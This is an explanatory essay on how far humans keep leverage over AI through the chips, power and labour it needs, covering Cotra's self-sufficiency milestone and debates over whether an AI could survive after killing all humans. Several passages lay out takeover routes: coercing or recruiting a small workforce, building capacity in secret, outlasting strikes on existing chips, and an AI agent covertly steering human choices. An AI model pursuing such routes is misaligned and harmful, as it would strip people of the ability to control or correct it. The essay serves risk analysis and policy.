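# When humans would lose their leverage over AI: the inputs AI still needs and the point of no return

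## What humans supply to AI and why it gives them leverage

Artificial intelligence depends on a large physical industry. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a very long list of numbers, and it does nothing until somebody loads it onto specialised chips in a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity. People make the chips, put up the buildings, run the power plants and replace the parts that fail. If all of those people stopped work, AI would run only as long as the existing machines lasted without them.

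This gives people a hold over AI, and over the companies that run it, even if the AI itself turns out badly. But people may lose that hold, because robots and automated factories might one day do all of this work. The machines would then keep running even if every person on Earth went on strike. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could carry on and grow with no people at all. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about robots and self-driving cars, has a median estimate of fifty years and gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

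Leverage over AI is the ability to change how AI systems, or those who run them, behave by withholding something they need and cannot soon replace. To judge how much leverage people have, we have to know what AI needs and who supplies it.

### From quartz to a running model

The AI production stack is everything it takes to make and run AI, from mines to data centres, including the machines and people that maintain them. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive atlas of this supply chain, divides it into 109 stages in 15 countries. It marks 32 of these stages as chokepoints, meaning that a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

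AI's supply chain starts with mining. Spruce Pine, a town in North Carolina, dominates the supply of high-purity quartz, and the copper, tin, iron ore and rare earths come from elsewhere. Miners drill, blast and haul, and mechanics maintain the trucks and crushers. These jobs are hard to gather in one place because, as Lee points out, if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

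Chemical plants then produce silicon pure enough for electronics, along with the gases and coatings that chipmaking uses up. Operators at these plants monitor temperature and purity and fix faults. Other workers grow the silicon into ingots and slice these into thin discs called wafers. Some supplies come from other industries. Steel mills in Ukraine, for example, were once the main source of the neon in chipmakers' lasers.

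Chip factories, or fabs, print circuits onto the wafers. The hardest step needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and its engineers assemble, install and service them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design AI chips, but one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work inside a fab. People are there because the machines break down at all hours, and fixing them takes very specific knowledge.

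Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that sits beside each chip. Their technicians run the memory fabs, and TSMC's staff join memory and processor into one package. Server makers such as Dell then combine the packages with thousands of cheaper parts for networking, power and cooling. Assembly workers fit the boards, cables and pipes and test the result. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this assembly step as much harder to trace than the rest, because it involves many components and is spread over Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

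AI also needs people to build, maintain and power its data centres. Electricians, pipefitters and construction crews build them, and the Washington think tank CSIS, in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, treats the supply of such skilled tradespeople as one of the things the American build-out depends on. Technicians then replace parts that fail. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI puts the total power capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 at roughly tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Supplying that power takes plant operators and line crews. AI also relies on the workers who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable.

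People work directly on the model only in the last stage of the supply chain. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists as data providers and annotators, find people to write and label training material. Researchers and engineers design the training, and managers decide what to train and what to release.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people in total are necessary to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not object. Cotra made this guess while asking for someone to count the workers properly, stage by stage, and track how the number shrinks. Globaia's atlas records sites and dependencies but not workers.

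*Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper on supply-chain chokepoints, finds that the stages of the AI supply chain closer to the mine have fewer suppliers. This concentration gives leverage to the firms or countries that own or govern the chokepoints. Miners and refinery workers have that leverage only if the owners can't replace them.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of why being needed is a form of power. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to a relation, not to a person or group, so calling someone powerful means nothing until we say over whom. One party's power over another, he wrote, "resides implicitly in the other's dependency".

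Emerson then defined dependence. How much A depends on B rises with how much A cares about the goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with A's chances of reaching those goals some other way. The cost of the other way counts too, so an alternative that exists but is ruinously expensive frees A only a little. In symbols, with P for power and D for dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

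Whichever side depends less has the advantage, and the size of the advantage is the difference between the two.

An AI company depends heavily on the people who run the fab that makes its chips, because it badly wants the chips and has almost nowhere else to get them. It depends less on its programmers than it once did. It wants code just as much as before, but it can get most of that code from its own models, so the programmers have lost power even though they are no worse at their jobs. People can lose this kind of leverage while everyone keeps working as usual.

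Leverage can also exist without anyone noticing. Emerson treated power as a potential that shows only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse. So the fact that nobody has yet shut down a chip factory to change an AI company's behaviour is weak evidence about whether doing so would work.

Leverage also depends on how much humans need AI. If hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on AI, humans' advantage shrinks even while AI still needs all its technicians. This is one reason humans may not use their leverage.

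Emerson's other ingredient of dependence is caring about the goal, which a machine might not do. Threatening to switch off an AI system that had no stake in staying on would not change its behaviour, although switching it off would still stop it. For now this makes little practical difference, because leverage over AI is mostly leverage over companies, which have investors and customers to lose.

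An unequal relation also gives the weaker side reasons to change it, and Emerson listed four ways the balance can shift. The side that depends more can stop wanting what the other side supplies, or find another source for it, as a company does when it replaces technicians with robots. It can also become more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives, as a union does when it keeps strike-breakers out.

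Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, applied much the same reasoning to governments. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources: their authority, the number of people who help them, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. All six depend on cooperation, even punishment, because police and soldiers are subjects too and may go slow or mutiny. Rulers therefore lose power when people stop cooperating, provided that the refusal is widespread and continues under repression. Sharp added that this takes organised groups, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one at a time.

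The French empire faced this in October 1947, when African railway workers in French West Africa went on strike. Cooper (1996), in *'Our Strike'*, describes how 20,000 workers shut down most rail traffic across the territory, in most regions for five and a half months. They wanted a single scale of pay and benefits for Africans and white Frenchmen, and they won a good part of it. By 1950 the share of the workforce in the permanent grades had risen from about 12% to over 31%. Cooper notes that both sides fought the strike as a labour dispute, and that the union's case for equal pay assumed the colonies would stay French. Still, officials had to recognise that their authority "was no longer as colonial as it once was", and Cooper considers that realisation an important part of the rethinking of French rule in the mid-1950s.

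The railway hired more than 2,000 strike-breakers, which was not nearly enough. If it had found 20,000 with the right skills at a bearable cost, the strike would presumably have ended very differently. The strikers' place in the economy also mattered. Railway and dock workers were often prominent in the general strikes across Africa after the Second World War, according to *Transport Workers, Strikes and the “Imperial Response”* (1988), and a colony that depends on exports can hardly do without either group.

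Sharp could assume that a ruler would always need people to do things like drive the trains and carry the rifles. The worry about AI starts from the possibility that this may stop being true, either for a government or company that has machines to do the work or for the machines themselves.

### Labour, supply and law

People could use three different levers against an AI system or its owners, and these would not all fail at the same moment.

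Humans can gain leverage by withholding labour, as railway workers do when they strike. If fab technicians, power-line crews or data-centre staff stopped work, the machines would eventually stop too. A strike requires many people to act together and make sacrifices, and it works only until robots can do their jobs.

Cutting off physical supply means disconnecting the power, stopping shipments of chips or closing the site. Far fewer people can do this, perhaps a single control room in the case of electricity. Governments already restrict supply in this way. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and with several allies it also controls the equipment for making them. These controls have an effect, but chips still get through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100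 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Huawei, cut off from TSMC, has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain. Smuggling and separate manufacturing are both alternatives in Emerson's sense, and any attempt to deny hardware to an AI system will have similar gaps for as long as some people are willing to supply what others withhold.

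People's ability to cut off AI's power could outlast AI's need for human labour. People could still shut down a power station that runs itself if they physically controlled the site and could reach the breakers. They would lose this leverage if AI systems, or people acting for them, came to control and defend the site.

Legal authority over owners is the easiest form of leverage to use, because a court or regulator can order a company to withdraw a model or halt a training run without anyone having to go on strike. In July 2026, Representative Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. But regulators can't see much of what they might need to stop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that existing and proposed rules largely don't require companies to disclose how far they have handed their research over to AI.

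A legal order to switch off a system also works only if someone obeys it or someone goes to the building and enforces it by force. The law is therefore effective as long as owners fear fines and prison, owners can still stop their own systems, and the state could cut the supply if they refused. If no owner controls a system, only the physical levers are left.

### Where things stand in late 2026

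AI has quickly taken on a larger role in its own development. More than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase now comes from Claude, Pistillo and colleagues report, and the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and concluded, according to Globaia's summary, that AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

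A walkout by researchers would therefore still hurt, though surely less than it would have two years ago. The companies also have a strong reason to automate more of the work, since Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human to respond. And people may have little real control over the decisions they still make. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting.

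Physical work is different because mines, fabs, power lines and data centres still need people to handle irregular tasks and repairs. Cotra, the more optimistic of the two forecasters, says manufacturers are making humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but concedes that they are "not very useful right now".

Progress in software has not reduced AI's dependence on human workers, and may have increased it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people, but a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is being made today. If that is right, cheap and plentiful AI systems that can do research make chips and electricity more valuable, and for now producing both requires people.

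## Self-sufficient AI: what it means and its degrees

Workers would lose their leverage over AI once machines could do all the work of making and running it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the familiar term for very advanced AI, doesn't help much in identifying that point. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman on whether the company's GPT-6 Astra model qualifies: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Even if he is right, the power stations and chip factories behind Astra needed their workers as much after its launch as before.

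*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Ajeya Cotra proposed this as a more concrete milestone than AGI, a term she tries to avoid because she thinks it "practically begs to be watered down".

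### What counts as self-sufficient

Imagining that everyone has died can reveal human help that is easy to overlook, such as a worker who comes by twice a day to clear a jam in a factory that looks fully automatic. Cotra also chose this test because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AI systems killed everyone before they could maintain themselves, "they would be taking themselves down with us". AI systems that mean to outlive us would therefore need to be self-sufficient before deliberately causing human extinction.

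The test is lenient in one respect because it assumes that everyone is dead. Nobody is left to cut the power, and the AI systems can use all the trucks, copper and electricity that people now use for other things. An AI population could therefore pass the test and still lose a fight with living people who controlled the power stations.

In another respect the test is very hard, because the AI systems would have to multiply as well as survive. Just to keep running, they would need to operate swarms of robots that repair and eventually replace the power lines, the buildings and everything else that wears out. They could multiply at first through software, by training smaller versions of themselves or making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. The number of copies could then rise for a while even as chips wore out. Once those savings ran out, they would have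 to run the whole production stack themselves, from the quartz mine to the data centre, and keep enlarging it.

Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean that growth would stop only at hard physical limits. She expects this to involve colonising space, but lets readers who think that impossible stop at whatever number the Earth can support. Growth over many orders of magnitude would exhaust one material or energy source after another, so the AI systems would have to keep finding new ones. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. All this would take science well beyond what humans know today.

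Cotra's test requires more than AI would need to escape human leverage. A group of AI systems that could replace its own parts indefinitely but never grow would fail the test, even though a strike by human workers would not affect it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier suggested a similar idea as a definition of AGI, and Cotra cites it. By his definition, an AI is an AGI if it could keep civilisation going on its own after all humans disappeared, given a robot body. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference people feel between a tool that constantly needs human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

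Buterin's definition is quite different from Cotra's because it assumes the AI has a robot body and asks only what it could then do, whereas Cotra counts only the robots and factories that actually exist. Suppose an AI system could run every power plant in the world through robots, but nobody has built the robots and the utilities still use human crews. This system might well qualify as an AGI under Buterin's definition. Under Cotra's it probably isn't self-sufficient, because the grid could fail before it built the robots it needed, though she notes that a capable enough system might find some creative way out. The number of robots it started with would presumably matter a great deal.

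Cotra's version is more useful for assessing human leverage. The crews at those power plants could still do damage by striking, but their position would be weaker than it looked because their employer could start replacing them whenever it chose.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single threshold, and most industries are very far from it. Cotra later added a way to describe how far a sector has come. It uses two thought experiments, one in which all the humans stop working and one in which all the machines do.

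Loss from removing humans = 1 − (output of machines alone ÷ output of both together)

Loss from removing machines = 1 − (output of humans alone ÷ output of both together)

Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that every major sector would lose 100% of its output without humans, as has always been the case. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but the combine harvesters would sit idle if nobody could do any farm work. A sector reaches *adequacy* when this loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left.

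Machines can contribute a lot to output even if removing humans would cut it by 100%. When people and machines work separately, the losses from removing each add up to 100%. If people grew 60 tonnes of wheat in one field and robots grew 40 in another, removing the people would cut output by 60% and removing the robots would cut it by 40%. But a farmer and a tractor work together, and neither gets much done alone. Cotra estimates that removing all farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90% and removing the farmers would cut them by 100%, a total of more than 190%. The total can also be below 100%. If an office has human and AI translators, and either group could handle nine-tenths of the work alone, removing either one would cut output by only 10%.

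The table below uses invented figures to show how an imaginary industry that assembles servers would cross the thresholds. In each row, 100% is the industry's output at that time with people and AI working together. "Removing AI" means removing the AI systems and the robots they operate but keeping ordinary tools.

| Stage | Loss from removing humans | Loss from removing AI | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
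| AI plans the work and people do it | 100% | 30% | None |
| Robots alone finish one server in ten | 90% | 50% | Adequacy |
| Robots alone finish six in ten | 40% | 70% | Parity |
| People slow the robots down | −5% | 95% | Supremacy |

In the second row, a strike would still ruin the owner, but it could no longer stop production completely. In the third row, an owner with some savings could probably outlast the strike. In the last row, output rises by 5% when the workers leave, so the owner would benefit from a strike.

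The 40% in the third row doesn't establish parity by itself. If the industry would lose only 30% without its AI, people would still matter more than AI. Parity also depends on which machines we imagine removing, and Cotra refers to "machines" when defining adequacy but "AIs" when defining parity. Farming would already lose over 90% without its machinery, so if every tractor counted as part of the machine side, farming would reach parity almost as soon as adequacy.

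Chess programs reached supremacy some time ago. A human paired with a chess program can still draw against another program if the human defers to their own program on every move. Buterin also used board games to make this point, and defined *superintelligence* as the stage at which humans in the loop no longer add to productivity.

### AI research and AI production

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the others: AI research and the AI production stack. In April 2026 she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If AI agents had replaced all the human researchers, they would likely have got "catastrophically stuck", and progress would have stopped within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing large amounts of bad code might have moved the field forward a little over years. Nobody would test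 this, because no company would hand its research to AI when AI could only just do it.

Evidence since then is mostly about the other loss, the one from removing AI. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI is plausibly the reason that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's November report on Anthropic that the company appeared to have crossed this threshold already. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, removing it would cut that pace roughly in half, but removing the researchers might still eliminate nearly all of it. Parity requires that removing the researchers would slow progress less than removing the AI would, and a doubling of speed is not evidence of that.

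Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a test much like parity for programming alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An advantage of this test is that a company might really have to consider this choice. But wages would presumably affect the answer, and they don't enter into Cotra's comparison of output. Cotra's earlier definition of fully automated AI research was stricter than parity, because it required that firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%.

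In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described how AI's success in research might lead to success in production. At research parity, AI would supply the equivalent of millions of researchers in place of today's thousands, and she thought this would bring research supremacy within about a year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. After that, reaching the production thresholds would "mainly be a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and building enough machinery for it to operate.

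Cotra argues that at production supremacy, humans would be worse than useless at any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. Every country would depend on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried. She places this stage well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

Bare self-sufficiency is much closer to production adequacy, though somewhat harder to reach. Machines working alone would have to make chips and parts at least as fast as the old ones failed, and do so at every necessary stage. If a fab could run without people but the quartz mine could not, the fab would eventually stop too. But AI could become self-sufficient while people still did a large and valuable share of the work. Those people might still have good jobs and high wages.

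### How quickly firms would hand over the work

Cotra sees her definition's dependence on deployment as a strength because she expects deployment to come soon after capability. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. It isn't a heavily regulated consumer industry, and its people like new technology. AI companies are already trying hard to automate their own research, and Cotra guesses that chip designers are too. If other suppliers were slow to adopt AI, AI companies could enter those businesses themselves. And if the necessary capabilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will by then be doing much of the work, so firms could quickly swap in better ones. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra similarly thinks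 physical automation could follow within a year or two of AI outperforming the best experts at all computer work.

These reasons are more convincing for chip design than for the rest of the stack. Electricity is heavily regulated almost everywhere, and an AI company that wanted to take over its slow suppliers would have to take over a great many.

Timothy B. Lee's objection would apply even to firms that were eager to automate. He told Cotra and their interviewer, Clara Collier, that he expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the remainder and then expand the whole arrangement. For example, a robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair than one that walks, as long as somebody brings it the parts. He also wondered how much a chip factory would gain by replacing its staff, since it would save their salaries but might not run much faster. Collier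 answered that a shortage of trained people holds back new factories in America, and Cotra added that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage is of expertise that nobody has written down.

If Lee is right about the remaining few per cent, AI would not be self-sufficient even if Cotra is right about widespread adoption, because self-sufficiency requires machines that can do every necessary task. Firms have little reason to automate every task. Until a sector reaches supremacy, people still add to output, and a firm will keep them as long as they add more than they cost.

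AI could be self-sufficient while people are still employed, as long as robots could take over if those people vanished. A robot arm bolted to the floor couldn't take over a technician's work elsewhere in the building, but a general-purpose robot perhaps could. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. So the disagreement is largely about what kind of robots firms will buy.

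Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that AI could have all the capabilities before deployment begins. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, he argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to learn by doing tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

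He makes an exception to his general view of AI's effects for a future discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself, which is roughly what Cotra predicts. Systems that could learn a job from a handful of examples would need much less time on site. A couple of years seems plausible for AI research, where the firms own the whole process and work mostly in software. The same timeline for mines and power lines depends on fast-learning AI that Cotra expects but nobody has built yet.

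### How many people, and how skilled

Cotra thinks milestones short of full self-sufficiency will probably matter more to policymakers. These milestones depend on how many people a given AI population needs, and on whether those people must be experts or the AI has the expertise and can direct them.

Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could run a society in roughly this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people would put up with it, which he hoped they wouldn't. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was picturing millions of robots, with a few thousand humans doing odd jobs. Lee still disagreed, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across too many places.

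Lee also gave a reason to doubt that the number of people AI needs would settle at a thousand. If AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could instead use bad robots that broke down every week, and constantly repair or replace them. In his account, people stay necessary because there is too much leftover work for expensive, fragile machines to do. If that is right, the number might fall slowly for a long time and then go from thousands to zero rather quickly.

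The number of human workers an AI system needs matters because a smaller group is easier to coerce or recruit in secret. Nobody could secretly do this with ten million people, but if the system needed only thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of captives or willing defectors would become a serious concern.

Skill matters just as much. If AI needed a thousand particular engineers, they could stop it by refusing to work, but if any thousand people would do, nearly all of the world's eight billion people would have to refuse to have any effect.

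There may also be a time when nobody knows which of these milestones AI has passed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do some tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

### Ruling without self-sufficiency, and surviving without chips

An AI system that governed the world while people still mined its copper and repaired its power lines wouldn't be self-sufficient under Cotra's definition, since it would fail if everyone died. But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people in this way. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour, as Gene Sharp stressed, and many stayed in power for a long time anyway. AI might also become self-sufficient only after taking power, by manipulating or forcing people to build what it lacked,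 perhaps in secret. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

The opposite case is an AI population that could keep its power plants and data centres going for decades but couldn't make a new chip. It doesn't pass Cotra's test either, because its last working chip would eventually fail. But this dependence would give humans only weak leverage. Chip workers who went on strike might wait many years before the AI population had to give them anything, depending on how fast the existing machines wear out.

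## Living off existing machines versus replacing them

Chipmakers' leverage depends on how long existing chips would last if production stopped, and estimates range from a few years to many decades.

Writers on AI risk often approach this by imagining that every human dies at once but the machines remain intact, a thought experiment Cotra used to define self-sufficiency. They disagree about whether an AI that killed everyone would survive for long.

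### The case that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to a scene in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI). The group argued that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

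According to the post, AI needs humans for electricity because they run the power plants and make replacements for the many grid parts that break. Even with power, the post says, AI processors last only about five to seven years, and to replace them the AI would need the whole semiconductor supply chain. Much of what the engineers there know is local skill learned through apprenticeship, which other organisations have struggled to copy.

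A very capable AI might work all of this out by itself, but it couldn't be confident of that until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, since even people with good hands find some skills hard to learn.

AI Impacts argues that people would probably notice if the AI tested its skills first. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid.

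This answer is weaker than it looks, because companies want AI to do these things. An AI that learned to run a chip factory for its owner would be testing itself openly, and the owner would welcome it. AI Impacts considers that people might ask an AI to show it can rebuild itself, for instance by designing self-replicating space probes, and calls that an obviously dangerous request, but asking it to automate a factory sounds much more ordinary.

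The AI might also enslave or persuade the experts until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all of the relevant people, who live all over the world. That is a good answer while AI depends on tens of millions of workers, but it would be a poor one if the number fell to a few thousand. The post's narrow conclusion, that killing everyone at once is a mistake, also doesn't rule out an AI keeping its experts alive and under its control.

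Finally, the AI might not care about surviving. The argument assumes that it has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it continues to exist. AI Impacts notes that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. But the post acknowledges that murder-suicide happens among humans, and one reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* described how an AI might do this by accident. A fairly weak system would act out the part of an evil AI, do terrible damage without thinking ahead, and later find that it needs maintenance and that nobody is left to provide it. The AI Impacts argument does not cover such a system.

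The argument also has little bearing on a much stronger AI. Another reader objected that anything able to kill everyone in an instant would have been competent enough to secure its independence first. So the argument mostly concerns AI systems in between, which can plan for the long term and could kill everyone, but don't yet have an industry of their own.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

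Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might survive even without its own industry. In an online exchange, a critic had told him that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months if civilisation disappeared. Byrnes described a scenario in which all humans die and leave behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots could salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, build more robots from scavenged parts, and repair each other. He asked the critic what exactly would break so soon.

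Byrnes thought the hardware would last much longer than that. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and he cited reports of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip) lasting for decades. An AI that couldn't get new ones would presumably keep them clean and cool. The robots wouldn't need to be very good either, since students have built crude remote-controlled ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. Byrnes granted that the AI would need a long time before it could run a semiconductor supply chain, but said it would have "all the time in the world".

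The critic replied that the power generators would fail, the grid would collapse within days, and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most, which would stop every other project. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. He conceded that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but thought that a resourceful engineer or his AI could solve that problem.

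The critic then said they hadn't realised that Byrnes meant an AI off the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

Byrnes didn't say how long "slowly" would take. Earlier in the exchange, the critic had guessed that AI systems that took over without first automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and few easily accessible resources. Whether Byrnes's AI succeeds depends on whether it can rebuild industry before its salvaged machines wear out.

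### How long the electricity would last

The critic's estimate of days rested on posts in internet forums, but engineers would probably not find it absurd. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, and it can fail quickly even when people are working to save it. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the Texas grid's frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes during a winter storm in February 2021. After nine minutes, protective relays would have begun disconnecting power plants automatically. Operators prevented a total collapse by cutting off customers. Without operators, a grid might run for a while in mild weather, but it would have less protection against the first large imbalance.

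Backup power would keep some sites running a little longer. Crump reports that most telecommunications sites have batteries for 4 to 8 hours, and that critical sites such as data centres often have generators with enough fuel for more than 24 to 48 hours. After a week, only top-priority sites such as hospitals and radio stations would still have power, along with places that have their own solar or wind. But in Crump's scenario, people are still alive to send the remaining fuel to the hospitals. If everyone had vanished, nearly all the remaining power would come from solar and wind.

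The relays shut plants down to save them from damage, so much of the equipment would survive. But an AI would have trouble restarting that equipment. Gas compressors need electricity to send fuel to the power plants, and coal trains need working signals. Crump says even human crews might not know how to run many of these systems by hand.

Solar power avoids the fuel problem, but a large data centre needs many panels. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models an off-grid site in southern California with 50,000 GPUs and a load of 65.3 megawatts. The design has 264 megawatts of batteries and 447 megawatts of solar panels, nearly seven times the load, because the panels produce nothing at night. Somebody would also have to replace battery modules over the life of the site.

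That comes to about 9 kilowatts of panels per chip, roughly what a large house might have on its roof. Byrnes's picture of a chip running on rooftop panels is therefore about the right scale, and an AI that could stop at night would need fewer. But after a collapse, most AI chips would be in unpowered buildings with far too few panels. The AI would have to start with the few chips it could power and add others as its robots brought chips and panels together.

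### Stocks and flows

Byrnes and the critic were partly talking about different things. Byrnes was asking how far an AI could get on the *stock* of machines that already exist. The AI Impacts argument is mainly about losing the *flows* of fuel, spare parts and new chips that arrive each year.

If a constant fraction *f* of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after *t* years is

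N(t) = N₀(1 − f)^t

where N₀ is the number at the start. At 9% a year, half the chips remain after about 7 years, which is close to the lifetime that AI Impacts gives. At 2% a year, it takes about 34 years to lose half. The table shows what would be left of an imaginary stock of 10 million chips.

| Yearly failure rate | Half are gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years | Left after 100 years |
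|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2 million | 5.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 9% | 7 years | 3.9 million | 590,000 | 800 |
| 22% | 3 years | 830,000 | 5,800 | None |

Lee suggested a milder version of the thought experiment, in which only the semiconductor industry's employees disappear and the machines and textbooks remain. He thought the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories, so 30 years is a reasonable period to consider. If an AI took that long, it would still have over half its chips at the 2% rate and about 6% of them at the 9% rate. If it took 300 years, the low end of the critic's estimate, it would have about 23,000 chips left at 2% and none at 9%.

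An AI could make its stock of chips last longer by running only some of them and keeping the rest as spares. If it needed only 100,000 of the 10 million at a time, and these failed at 9% a year, it would use 9,000 spares a year. The spares would last 1,100 years if they didn't age in storage. They would age, so the real limit would be how long an unused chip stays usable. The formula therefore underestimates how long an AI could last if it needs only a small part of the chips it inherits.

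If factories supply *r* new chips a year and a fraction *f* of working chips fail each year, the stock settles at *r*/*f* instead of falling toward zero. To keep 10 million chips running, an AI would need 900,000 new ones a year at a 9% failure rate, or 200,000 at 2%. More durable chips would let it rely on a much smaller chip industry.

The same arithmetic applies to leverage while people are still alive. If every chip worker went on strike, an AI company would still have 91% of its chips a year later, even at the 9% failure rate. The strike would hurt the company before many chips failed, because it wants to grow, but it wouldn't stop the AI the company already had. Cutting off the electricity would stop that AI at once, or within days if the site had generators.

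### How fast AI chips really fail

Companies' frequent reports of AI hardware failures don't show that chips are short-lived. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found that a training run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or almost one per server per year. On 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes.

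But an interruption rarely means that a chip has died. In this kind of training all the GPUs work in step, so one fault stops the whole job. The causes of Meta's interruptions included software bugs, memory faults, problems with network switches and cables, and server maintenance. *Leto* (2026) separates faults after which the same hardware can carry on from faults that need a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

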